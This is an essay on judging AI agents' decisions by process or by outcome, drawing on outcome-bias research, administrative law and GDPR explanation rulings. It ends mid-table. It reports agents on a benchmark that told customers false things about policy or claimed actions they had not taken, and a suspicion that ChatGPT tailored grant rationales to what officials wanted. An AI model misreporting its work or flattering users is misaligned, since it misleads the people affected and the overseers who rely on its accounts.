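# Judging AI decisions by their reasons or by their results

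## Judging a decision by how it was made or by how it turned out

People can judge a decision by how it was made or by how it turned out. Judging how it was made means looking at the evidence used, the alternatives considered, and whether the decider followed the rules. A court reviewing a government agency looks mostly at the agency's reasons, while a buyer who rejects a machine for failing its performance test looks only at results. Careful decisions tend to turn out better than careless ones, so the two ways of judging often lead to the same verdict. But they differ often enough that any institution that assigns blame, rewards or compensation has to choose between them or combine them.

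The choice now arises for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. In an invented example, a benefits office has an AI agent decide disability claims by reading each application and the medical evidence. The agent decides 10,000 claims a year and refuses 4,000 of them. The office discovers a wrong approval at a review two years later, but it discovers a wrong refusal only if the person appeals, and 400 of the 4,000 people refused do so. The office must answer for every decision, even though nobody there can tell on the day whether it is correct.

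### What it means to answer for a decision

Accountability is the duty to answer to someone for a decision, by a known standard and with consequences. This follows the definition that the public administration scholar Bovens wrote for European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under that definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences range from a fine to a damaged reputation. On this view, if no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is also not enough, because an agency can publish everything it holds without any particular body examining it.

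Bovens had officials and organisations in mind as the actors. In the invented example, the actor is therefore the benefits office, and perhaps also the company that built the agent. The agent can supply material for their answer, but a court dissatisfied with that answer cannot fine the agent or end its career.

That leaves the standard. Under process accountability the forum judges how the decider reached the decision, whatever the result. Under outcome accountability it judges the result, whatever the method. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, treat these as pure types and observe that most working systems combine them. Hybrid accountability means judging on both, with a stated weight for each. In its simplest form:

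score = *w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *R*

Here *P* is the mark for process, *R* is the mark for the result, and *w* is the weight on process, between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives pure process accountability, and 0 gives pure outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, consider varying the weight by task.

Patil and colleagues also report each side's objections to the other. Defenders of process accountability think it unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for things beyond their control, since that rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Their opponents answer that pressure for results pushes people to find ways to control "uncontrollable" things, and that process rules easily become rituals that excuse failure.

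### Good decisions that end badly, and bad ones that end well

In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto classifies decisions by whether the decision was good or bad and whether its result was good or bad, and he names the four combinations. The table below uses his names and illustrates each with refusals by the invented claims agent.

| | Good result | Bad result |
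|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | *Deserved win.* The agent weighs the whole medical file and refuses. The claimant was able to work. | *Bad beat.* The agent weighs the whole file and refuses. A later scan reveals an illness that nobody could have known about. |
| **Bad process** | *Dumb luck.* The agent skips a specialist's letter and refuses. The letter would have changed nothing. | *Just deserts.* The agent skips the letter and refuses. The letter showed that the claimant could not work. |

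Otto thinks dumb luck, where a flawed decision turns out well, does the most damage, because the decider is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw and then repeats the mistake. A decision that ended well therefore deserves the same scrutiny as one that ended badly.

People find it hard to judge a decision by how it was made, because knowing the result affects how they see the process. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the error of rating a decision as better or worse because of a result that the decider could not have known. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In the first, they asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from +3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and reminded them to rate the thinking behind each one. In one case, a man of 55 has a heart condition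 that has stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the patient had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points.

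Each student saw both endings, placed far apart in the questionnaire, but many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have narrowed the gap between the ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving each of 692 people the heart case with only one ending. People rated the decision 1.78 on average when it ended in success and 0.68 when it ended in failure, a wider gap than in the original study.

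The two studies differ on whether people regard outcome bias as a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had let results count anyway. In the larger study, only 44 people said they should ignore the result, and they too rated the successful operation higher. Most of the others firmly believed that the result should matter. Participants were asked just after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their own ratings. Still, people seem less likely to regard outcome bias as a mistake than the eight students' answers suggested.

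Baron and Hershey thought that results sometimes matter. Their students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so they could learn nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. But someone who knows less than the decision-maker did can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A reviewer who cannot tell what an AI agent relied on is in much the same position.

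Many tests of AI agents score only the final result, so an agent that succeeds by luck gets the same score as one that deserved to succeed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rescored three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy. They counted a success only if the agent also passed six checks, including whether it had obeyed the policy, described the policy truthfully and done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of customer. Mistral-Large-3's score on the shop tasks fell from 68% to 16%, below that of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on results alone.

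A language model did the grading. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that it rejected and agreed with it in about 94% of cases, but this check could not reveal violations that the grader missed. Their scoring rule is also stricter than a weighted sum because it multiplies the marks, so one failed check brings the score to zero whatever the result. An agent that misdescribes a refund rule scores zero, just like one that pays out a forbidden refund.

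### Logs, reasoned records and explanations

Judging a process requires evidence of it, and people often confuse three kinds of document that can provide it. A log records what a system did and when, but may leave out why. A reasoned record contains the evidence, criteria, alternatives and reasons, written down at the time of the decision. An explanation is an account written for the person affected or for a reviewer, possibly long after the decision.

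If the agent in the invented benefits office refused a claim, the log might show that it opened the application, retrieved two medical reports, searched the eligibility rules and issued the refusal ninety seconds later. The reasoned record would add which report the agent preferred and why, which criterion the claimant failed to meet, and whether the agent considered asking for another examination. The explanation would be the letter the claimant receives.

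Logs are the most plentiful of these, because developers need them for repairs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the message. The person whose account or transaction changed often gets no equivalent record. Keeping everything would not solve this, since large logs expose private data to developers and auditors who do not need it. Cao and colleagues also note that a log can list the right tools in the right order while the agent is telling the customer something false.

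Some proposals would add an agent's reasoning to the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to capture an agent's inputs, actions and outputs together with its reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. A trace is useful only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the reasons in it match what produced the decision. A clearly written letter explaining a decision may also give reasons that don't match what produced it.

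The legal term "administrative record" adds to the confusion, because in American law it means all the material that was before the agency. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes this as closer to evidence and logs than to a record of one decision. An office could therefore hold thousands of pages on a claim and still have nothing that connects them to the refusal. The paper takes a practical test from the same body of law, under which a record is good enough if it permits review.

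### One decision or ten thousand

A claimant who has been refused wants to know whether the office was right to refuse her, while the official in charge wants to know whether the AI agent should keep deciding claims. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly useless for the other.

The result of a single decision is weak evidence of how well the decision was made. Baron and Hershey note that a decider can learn about probabilities from results only within a sequence of similar decisions. Suppose that careful surgeons lose 8% of their patients in a certain operation, careless ones lose 16%, and one surgeon in ten is careless. After a single death, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 10% to about 18%, so the surgeon was still much more likely to have been careful. After 1,000 similar operations, a careful surgeon will have lost about 80 patients and a careless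 one about 160. Chance typically shifts either figure by only ten or so, so the number of deaths now shows almost beyond doubt whether the surgeon is careful.

A good overall record does not show that a particular decision was made well. An agent that decides 95% of claims correctly may still have refused one claimant because it misread a date. Equally, a reviewer could read a hundred refusals and find each one defensible, but miss that the agent resolves doubtful cases against one group more often than another, because that pattern appears only in the totals.

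Evaluating the system therefore requires separate evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies add a dossier on each AI system to the traditional record. It would document how the agency designed, tested, deployed and monitors the system, and whether a human reviews every output, only flagged cases or none. The agency would need to explain any difference in performance between protected groups. The dossier would also provide material for an audit, in which someone who did not build or run the system examines its records and performance.

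### Why nobody may know whether the decision is correct

The result of a decision often comes later. Otto compares the decider to a forecaster who has data only up to today, and the later judge to a statistician who fits a smooth curve to the whole series. When the series suddenly jumps, the forecaster lags behind for a while, even with a sound method, but the curve passes smoothly through the jump as though someone had seen it coming. In the benefits office, a wrong approval takes two years to come to light. Even after such a wait, the verdict can depend on when the judge looks. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of an analyst who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the analyst had the timing wrong but was still far closer than most experts.

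In other cases waiting doesn't help, because nobody ever sees what would have happened under the other decision. The two-year review covers only people who receive the benefit, so the office never learns whether a refused claimant would have passed. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for the gap in data that arises when the decision itself determines which results are seen. Of the 4,000 refusals, 3,600 produce no further information, and how well the 400 appeals represent them depends on who appeals.

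Knowing what the other option would have produced would not guarantee a fair judgement either. In medicine that result is usually unknown, so Baron and Hershey used gambles, where they could reveal it. In one case, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, people rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that he would have won.

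People would also disagree about whether some decisions were correct even if they had every fact. Otto recalls a dry year when duck numbers were low but the model that guided American hunting rules prescribed a generous season. Managers would have learned a great deal from a heavy harvest in a poor year, and following the model kept everyone committed to the system, but it also put the ducks at risk. The technical team accepted the prescription, but the regulators then did not use the full season. Otto still asks whether the decision was a deserved win or dumb luck.

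Disability claims raise the same problem. Two doctors can agree on every scan but disagree about whether someone in that much pain can hold a job. Officials can also disagree about whether it is worse to pay someone who does not qualify or to turn away someone who does. An agent that leans towards the lesser error will look biased to anyone who ranks the errors the other way. When an appeal tribunal overturns one of the agent's refusals, the office can conclude that the agent was wrong only if it accepts the tribunal's view of what disability means.

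## How administrative law judges decisions by their reasons

Courts were reviewing decisions that nobody could prove right or wrong long before AI agents existed. A judge who hears a challenge to a car safety rule or a refusal of citizenship usually cannot tell what the best decision was, and the law generally forbids judges to replace the agency's view with their own. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, therefore relies mostly on process accountability. The court asks for the agency's reasons and checks whether they are sound. If they aren't, the court normally cancels the decision and sends it back, and the agency may reach the same result again for better reasons.

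According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, American courts came to judge agencies' decisions by their reasons because the agencies' work grew too technical for outsiders to check directly. Judges could not redo the science behind a pollution limit, but they could read the record and see whether the agency had explained its decision. Even when judges look at the substance of a decision, they often ask only whether it was plausible.

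### What an American court asks

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs American courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. Over several decades, the Supreme Court developed this standard into a series of questions about the agency's reasons.

A court reviewing an agency's decision begins with the ground the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and the managers of a utility company. The managers had bought shares in the company while it was reorganising, and the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission believed that earlier court decisions on the duties of company managers required this, but the Supreme Court read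 those decisions differently. The Commission's lawyers argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the refusal anyway, but the Court would not consider a ground the Commission itself had not relied on. The Commission then reconsidered the case and refused again, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld the refusal in 1947.

Although the managers gained nothing in the end, the rule stops an agency from deciding first and looking for a justification only if someone sues. Without it, the agency's lawyers could choose the reasons for a decision that Congress had given to the agency's officials. By the same logic, the invented benefits office could not justify a bad refusal by asking its AI agent for a better explanation two years later.

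Next, the court compares the reasons with the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal road safety agency had scrapped a rule that would have made carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in nearly all new cars, most of them easy to detach, and the agency doubted that enough people would leave them attached to make the rule worth its cost. The Supreme Court pointed out that this was an argument only against the belts. The agency had never discussed requiring airbags alone, although it had earlier found that airbags save lives. A majority also thought that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, because people who don't bother to fasten an ordinary belt might not bother to detach an automatic one.

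Under the test from that case, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. A decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or contradicted its own evidence. It also fails if the explanation is too implausible to attribute to the agency's expertise or a difference of opinion. The justices sent the question back to the agency without ruling that cars needed airbags.

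Reasons can satisfy both of these tests and still be a pretence. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said that the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question. But internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the voting rights explanation was contrived and sent the decision back. The government then held the census without the question.

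Courts rarely go this far. They normally accept an official's stated reason as the real one, and look into the official's mind only when there are strong signs of bad faith. Unstated political motives also don't by themselves make an agency's decision unlawful. To find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones, a court needs evidence beyond what the agency wrote for it. In the benefits office, the reasoned record would show the ground for a refusal, and the medical file would show whether the agent had dealt with the evidence. If the office had told the agent to refuse more claims to save money, probably only the instructions themselves would reveal it.

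### Duties to give reasons in Britain, the European Union and Canada

English law has no general rule that public bodies must give reasons, although many statutes require them. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences challenged how the Home Secretary set the minimum period each had to serve. He took advice from the judges but did not tell the prisoners what they advised or why he had departed from it. The House of Lords held that fairness required him to tell them both. Lord Mustill's argument was largely practical. A prisoner who knew only the number of years could not tell whether the Home Secretary had made a mistake, so the right to challenge the decision in court was of little use. This argument did not depend on the idea that people deserve reasons as a matter of respect.

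English courts are somewhat more relaxed than American ones about reasons officials give after a decision. Under *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), officials may submit evidence to clarify their original reasons, but usually not to replace them.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, including both legislation and individual decisions, to state their reasons. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in each person's right to good administration. That article applies to the Union's own institutions and agencies, so national law mainly determines what reasons a national benefits office must give. Under EU law, the reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it, but they need not address every point of fact and law.

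The Court of Justice has linked this duty to technical uncertainty. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the European Commission had refused to exempt a Japanese electron microscope from customs duty, saying that a European company made an equivalent one. The Court held that careful examination and adequate reasons matter even more when an institution has discretion over complex technical questions, because judges cannot otherwise check whether it used that discretion on a proper basis. The Court annulled the decision, partly because the Commission's expert group lacked the scientific knowledge to compare the microscopes.

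Canada's Supreme Court set out the most complete version of the approach in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception to citizenship by birth for children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Court found this unreasonable because the Registrar had not dealt with strong signs that Parliament meant the exception only for children of people with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

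The Court held that an official's own reasons must justify the decision, even if someone else could have justified it. If those reasons have a basic gap, judges should not fill it. The reasons must also respond to what is at stake for the person, so refusing someone a disability income would require strong reasons. In Vavilov's own case, the Court saw only one possible answer and confirmed his citizenship without sending the matter back.

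### How reasons can fail when nobody knows the right answer

A court can reject reasons without knowing the right answer, because reasons contain claims that the court can check separately from the conclusion. The table gives examples from imaginary refusals by the benefits office's agent. In each example, the reviewer can judge the reasons without knowing whether the claimant can work.

| Fault in the reasons | Example | What the reviewer needs in order to find it |
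|---|---|---|
| False fact | The agent relies on a 2019 scan as the most recent one, but the file holds a scan from 2025. | The file |
| Missing evidence | The agent never mentions a specialist's letter that supports the claim. | The file |
| Irrelevant factor | The agent counts two earlier applications against the claimant. | The eligibility rules |
| Contradiction | The agent accepts that the claimant cannot sit for more than ten minutes and finds that she can do a desk job. | Only the reasons |

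The strongest argument for judging decisions by a reasoned record is that the office can find faults sooner, in more cases, and in enough detail to fix them. It can check the record on the day of the decision, and it can check every refusal, including the many that nobody appeals. When a reviewer finds a fault in the record, the office learns what to repair, whereas an overturned refusal on its own shows only that something went wrong.

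But the test can only rule out bad reasons. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's first decision and upheld its second, although the result for the managers was the same. Sound reasons can also support opposite results. When medical opinions conflict, one official could reasonably refuse a claimant whom another could approve, and a court might have to uphold either decision. So a court that upholds a refusal has not shown that the claimant can work.

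### The humanities grants and ChatGPT's rationales

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (May 2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, described how officials had chosen which grants to cancel and ruled the cancellations unlawful.

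Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body inside the President's executive office, ran the selection. New executive orders had required agencies to end funding related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the Endowment's staff had rated its grants by how much they concerned DEI and related subjects. Fox used ChatGPT to find more candidates among the grants that the Endowment's staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted in the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

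Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale". Many made little sense. ChatGPT linked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the project celebrated the architecture and culture of the period. It also linked a plan to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra to DEI, on the grounds that the recordings were valuable cultural heritage. It classed a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as related to DEI, but not a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. By McMahon's count, the government cancelled 1,057 grants solely because this process had marked them as related to DEI.

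The Endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationales showed no connection to DEI. DOGE refused, then wrote and sent the cancellation letters under his name. In one version, DOGE told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the grant agreement, although nobody had checked whether individual grantees had broken their agreements. That version mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

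The court learned most of this only because it insisted on seeing what the officials had used at the time. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record. In December 2025, McMahon found that these contained no explanation of how officials had selected the grants, who had applied the criteria or what information they had reviewed. She refused to accept justifications written afterwards. Citing *State Farm*, she held that she could not assess the agency's reasoning without the missing material, and she later compared the situation to the census case. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

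The final ruling, however, rests on other grounds. McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it saw in them and their association with the Biden administration. She held that it had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. She also held that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, because Congress had given it no authority over the Endowment's grants.

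The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim in a grant dispute, and the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning it. The case is therefore not a precedent for the view that AI-written reasons fail the ordinary test of reasoned decision-making.

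Its main lesson for AI is that officials who adopt an AI's reasons are responsible for them. The government's lawyers argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and had then adopted the output as its own. McMahon likened the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and blames ChatGPT. The government could not name any grant that Fox had left in place after reading the rationale and disagreeing with it. Under oath, he defended some of the worst examples, agreeing that a film about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust was related to DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

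McMahon also used reasons to work out who had made the decision. McDonald testified that he had made the final decision, but he could not explain why the government had kept some grants and cancelled others. McMahon took this as further evidence that McDonald had exercised no real authority. An official who signs an AI agent's refusals but cannot explain them would be in much the same position.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering whether the government's cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. A reversal could also undo McMahon's ruling that ChatGPT's rationales were the government's own.

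### Whether the existing duties are enough for machines

Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt (2021) argue in *What's in the Box?* that decisions made with a computer's help should meet the standard of explanation that already applies to officials. Officials must connect the facts of the case to the legal rules, but the law has never required them to reveal what happened in their brains. A public body can explain a decision that software helped to produce in the same way. Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test", in which a reviewer assesses draft decisions without knowing whether a person or a computer wrote them.

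The humanities case gives this view some support. Old rules about complete records and official responsibility were enough for McMahon to expose a bad process, and she needed no theory of how ChatGPT works.

AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, published the opposing argument in November 2025, that generated reasons take too little effort to prove that anyone thought about the decision. Judges have traditionally been able to infer care from good written reasons, because an official who has not read the file will struggle to write them. Suppose officials treat 80% of claims with care, and careful work always produces adequate reasons, while careless work produces them only one time in five. A judge who sees adequate reasons can then raise the estimated chance that the official took care from 80% to about 95%. If a language model writes adequate reasons for every claim, whether or not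 anyone took care, the estimate stays at 80%.

This weakens the case for a blind comparison of drafts. Such a test measures whether a computer can write reasons as good as an official's, which has become easy, but it can't show whether anyone weighed the evidence. Reasons that are easy to write still give the person affected something to challenge. If a refusal letter relies on the wrong scan, the claimant can point this out whether an official or a language model wrote the letter. So good reasons are now weaker evidence of careful work, but courts can still reject bad ones as readily as before.

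Bad rationales may become rarer. ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants were easy to see through, partly because Fox had limited them to 120 characters. A current model could write a fluent page about each grant. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied rationales to satisfy it. She had no direct evidence for this, and ChatGPT answered no for some grants. But researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer.

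The most damaging evidence in the case came from the prompt, the spreadsheets, the emails and the sworn testimony of the people who had used them. A court reviewing more polished AI-written reasons will need similar evidence of what the system received and what officials did with its output. Someone refused benefits is unlikely to have the lawyers to extract thousands of documents from the government. The duty to give reasons therefore protects her much less, unless the office keeps the agent's instructions and sources with each decision from the start.

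### What it costs to give reasons

Giving reasons can also take too much time and work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of the American limit on fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency revised in 2024. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the agency's preamble ran to 200 pages. The paper attributes this to procedural requirements that have built up over time, and to lawsuits that make them more burdensome. Agencies write defensively, so rulemaking is slow and hard for the public to follow, even though each requirement made an individual decision easier to review.

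The example does not show how much of the three years went into giving reasons. The agency also had to assess the research on air pollution and health, and it would have needed much of that work to choose a sensible limit even if no court could review the decision. A national pollution limit is also an extreme case, because it affects whole industries that have the money to challenge any gap in the reasoning. Adequate reasons for refusing one disability claim might fit on two pages.

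But a benefits office makes thousands of such decisions. If an official spent half an hour writing reasons for each of the 4,000 refusals, the work would take 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. An AI agent can write them at almost no cost, but an official who spent ten minutes checking each letter against the file would still need about 670 hours. Without some such check, good letters would be little evidence that anyone had considered the claims carefully. The paper itself proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems, since an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions.

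## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

The public-law duty to give reasons does not bind a bank or a phone company. When a private company in the European Union uses an automated system to refuse someone, that person relies mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation. In 2025, in a dispute over the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that it does.

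### What the GDPR says

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The benefits office in the example would probably need such a law before its AI agent could refuse anyone.

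Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to tell people if it makes automated decisions of this kind. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the expected consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The wording is almost the same in all three.

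The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but in none of these articles. According to that recital, the safeguards for automated decisions should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are introductory passages that courts use to interpret the articles, but they cannot create a duty on their own.

### Whether these articles create a right to an explanation

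Goodman and Flaxman began the debate in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, first circulated in 2016. They thought the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for an applicant from a minority. They recognised that the most complex models would be hard to explain, but saw the requirement as a reason for computer scientists to design models that people could understand.

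Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation into the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the recital. They also argued that a controller has to supply the information under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they argued, it should require the same general description. They called this a right to be informed, and recommended that legislators add a right to an explanation.

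Selbst and Powles took the opposite view later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can do something with it, such as contest the decision. Someone who knows only that a lender uses income and payment history can't tell what to contest. They also doubted that general and specific explanations were so different. If a model always gives the same answer to the same data, anyone with a full account of the model and the person's data can work out the individual result. And a person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is something specific to explain.

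The drafting history supports Wachter and colleagues' reading, because legislators considered a clear right to an explanation and left it out. But that reading makes the right to contest a decision hard to use, and EU courts usually interpret individual rights according to their purpose.

Edwards and Veale thought people would gain little from the right even if it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information and leaves them to protect themselves, although most lack the time, money and expertise to do so. In the benefits office, nine out of ten people who are refused don't appeal. An explanation also covers only one person's case, so it cannot reveal that the system treats a whole group worse. Edwards and Veale expected more from duties that don't depend on someone complaining, such as assessing a system's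 risks before using it and having outsiders certify it. They saw some promise in explanations that focus on one person's data and how changing it would affect the result.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The rights in Article 22 give little protection if a company can avoid them by splitting a decision into two steps. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the calculation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

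In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. On SCHUFA's argument, the lender would have owed an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA could have explained the score but would have had no duty to do so. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so people do not have to invoke it to be protected.

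The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on automated decisions. If officials in the benefits office accepted almost every refusal the agent recommended, a claimant could argue that the agent's recommendation was the real decision. But the case involved two separate companies, so a court would still have to decide whether the same reasoning applies within one organisation.

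### The phone contract in Vienna

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good, which makes the refusal puzzling. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR because it did not give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least properly justify why it could not. That ruling was final, but a second court, which had to enforce it, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

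According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. A leaflet about how credit agencies generally work would therefore not be enough. Nor would a plausible letter written afterwards without looking at the calculation, because "actually applied" requires faithful reasons. A customer who is refused despite a good score has an obvious reason to doubt the company's account. Most people have no such clue and must trust the account or ask a regulator to check it.

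The Court based this right on Article 15, so it did not need to turn Recital 71 into a binding rule. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people need an explanation to use their right to contest the decision. A general description of the controller's system is not enough. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes a passage in which the explanation concerns how the controller used that person's data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile".

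A controller does not meet the duty by handing over the algorithm, because the GDPR requires information in a concise and intelligible form. Few customers could work out from a page of equations why the company refused them, even though the page may contain everything that determined their score. The Court also held that a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty, and that the controller must explain even a complicated system. The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to a language model, because a disability claimant could learn nothing about her claim from its billions of numerical weights.

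Companies often object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access to information if disclosure would endanger such secrets, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the customer may see. This partly answers Edwards and Veale, because an expert body may examine material that would mean little to the customer. But this review happens only if someone asks for an explanation and persists after the company objects.

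### An explanation of what would have changed the result

The Court suggested that a controller might tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this with Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the person's data that would have reversed the decision. In simplified form, the task is to

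minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*

where *x* is the person's real data, *x′* is the altered data, *f* is the scoring model, *t* is the pass mark and *d* measures the size of the change. Choosing *d* takes some judgement, because there is no natural way to compare an extra year at an address with one fewer unpaid bill. Wachter and colleagues suggested scaling each input by how much it usually varies between people.

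Suppose that a phone company accepts customers who score at least 50 on this invented formula:

score = 50 + 2*A* − 12*U* − 3*C*

*A* is the number of years at the current address, up to ten. *U* is the number of unpaid bills on record, and *C* is the number of credit checks in the last six months. An applicant has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid bill and one earlier credit check. Her score is 50 + 4 − 12 − 3 = 39, and the company refuses her. The table shows what would have happened with different data.

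| Data | Years at address | Unpaid bills | Credit checks | Score | Result |
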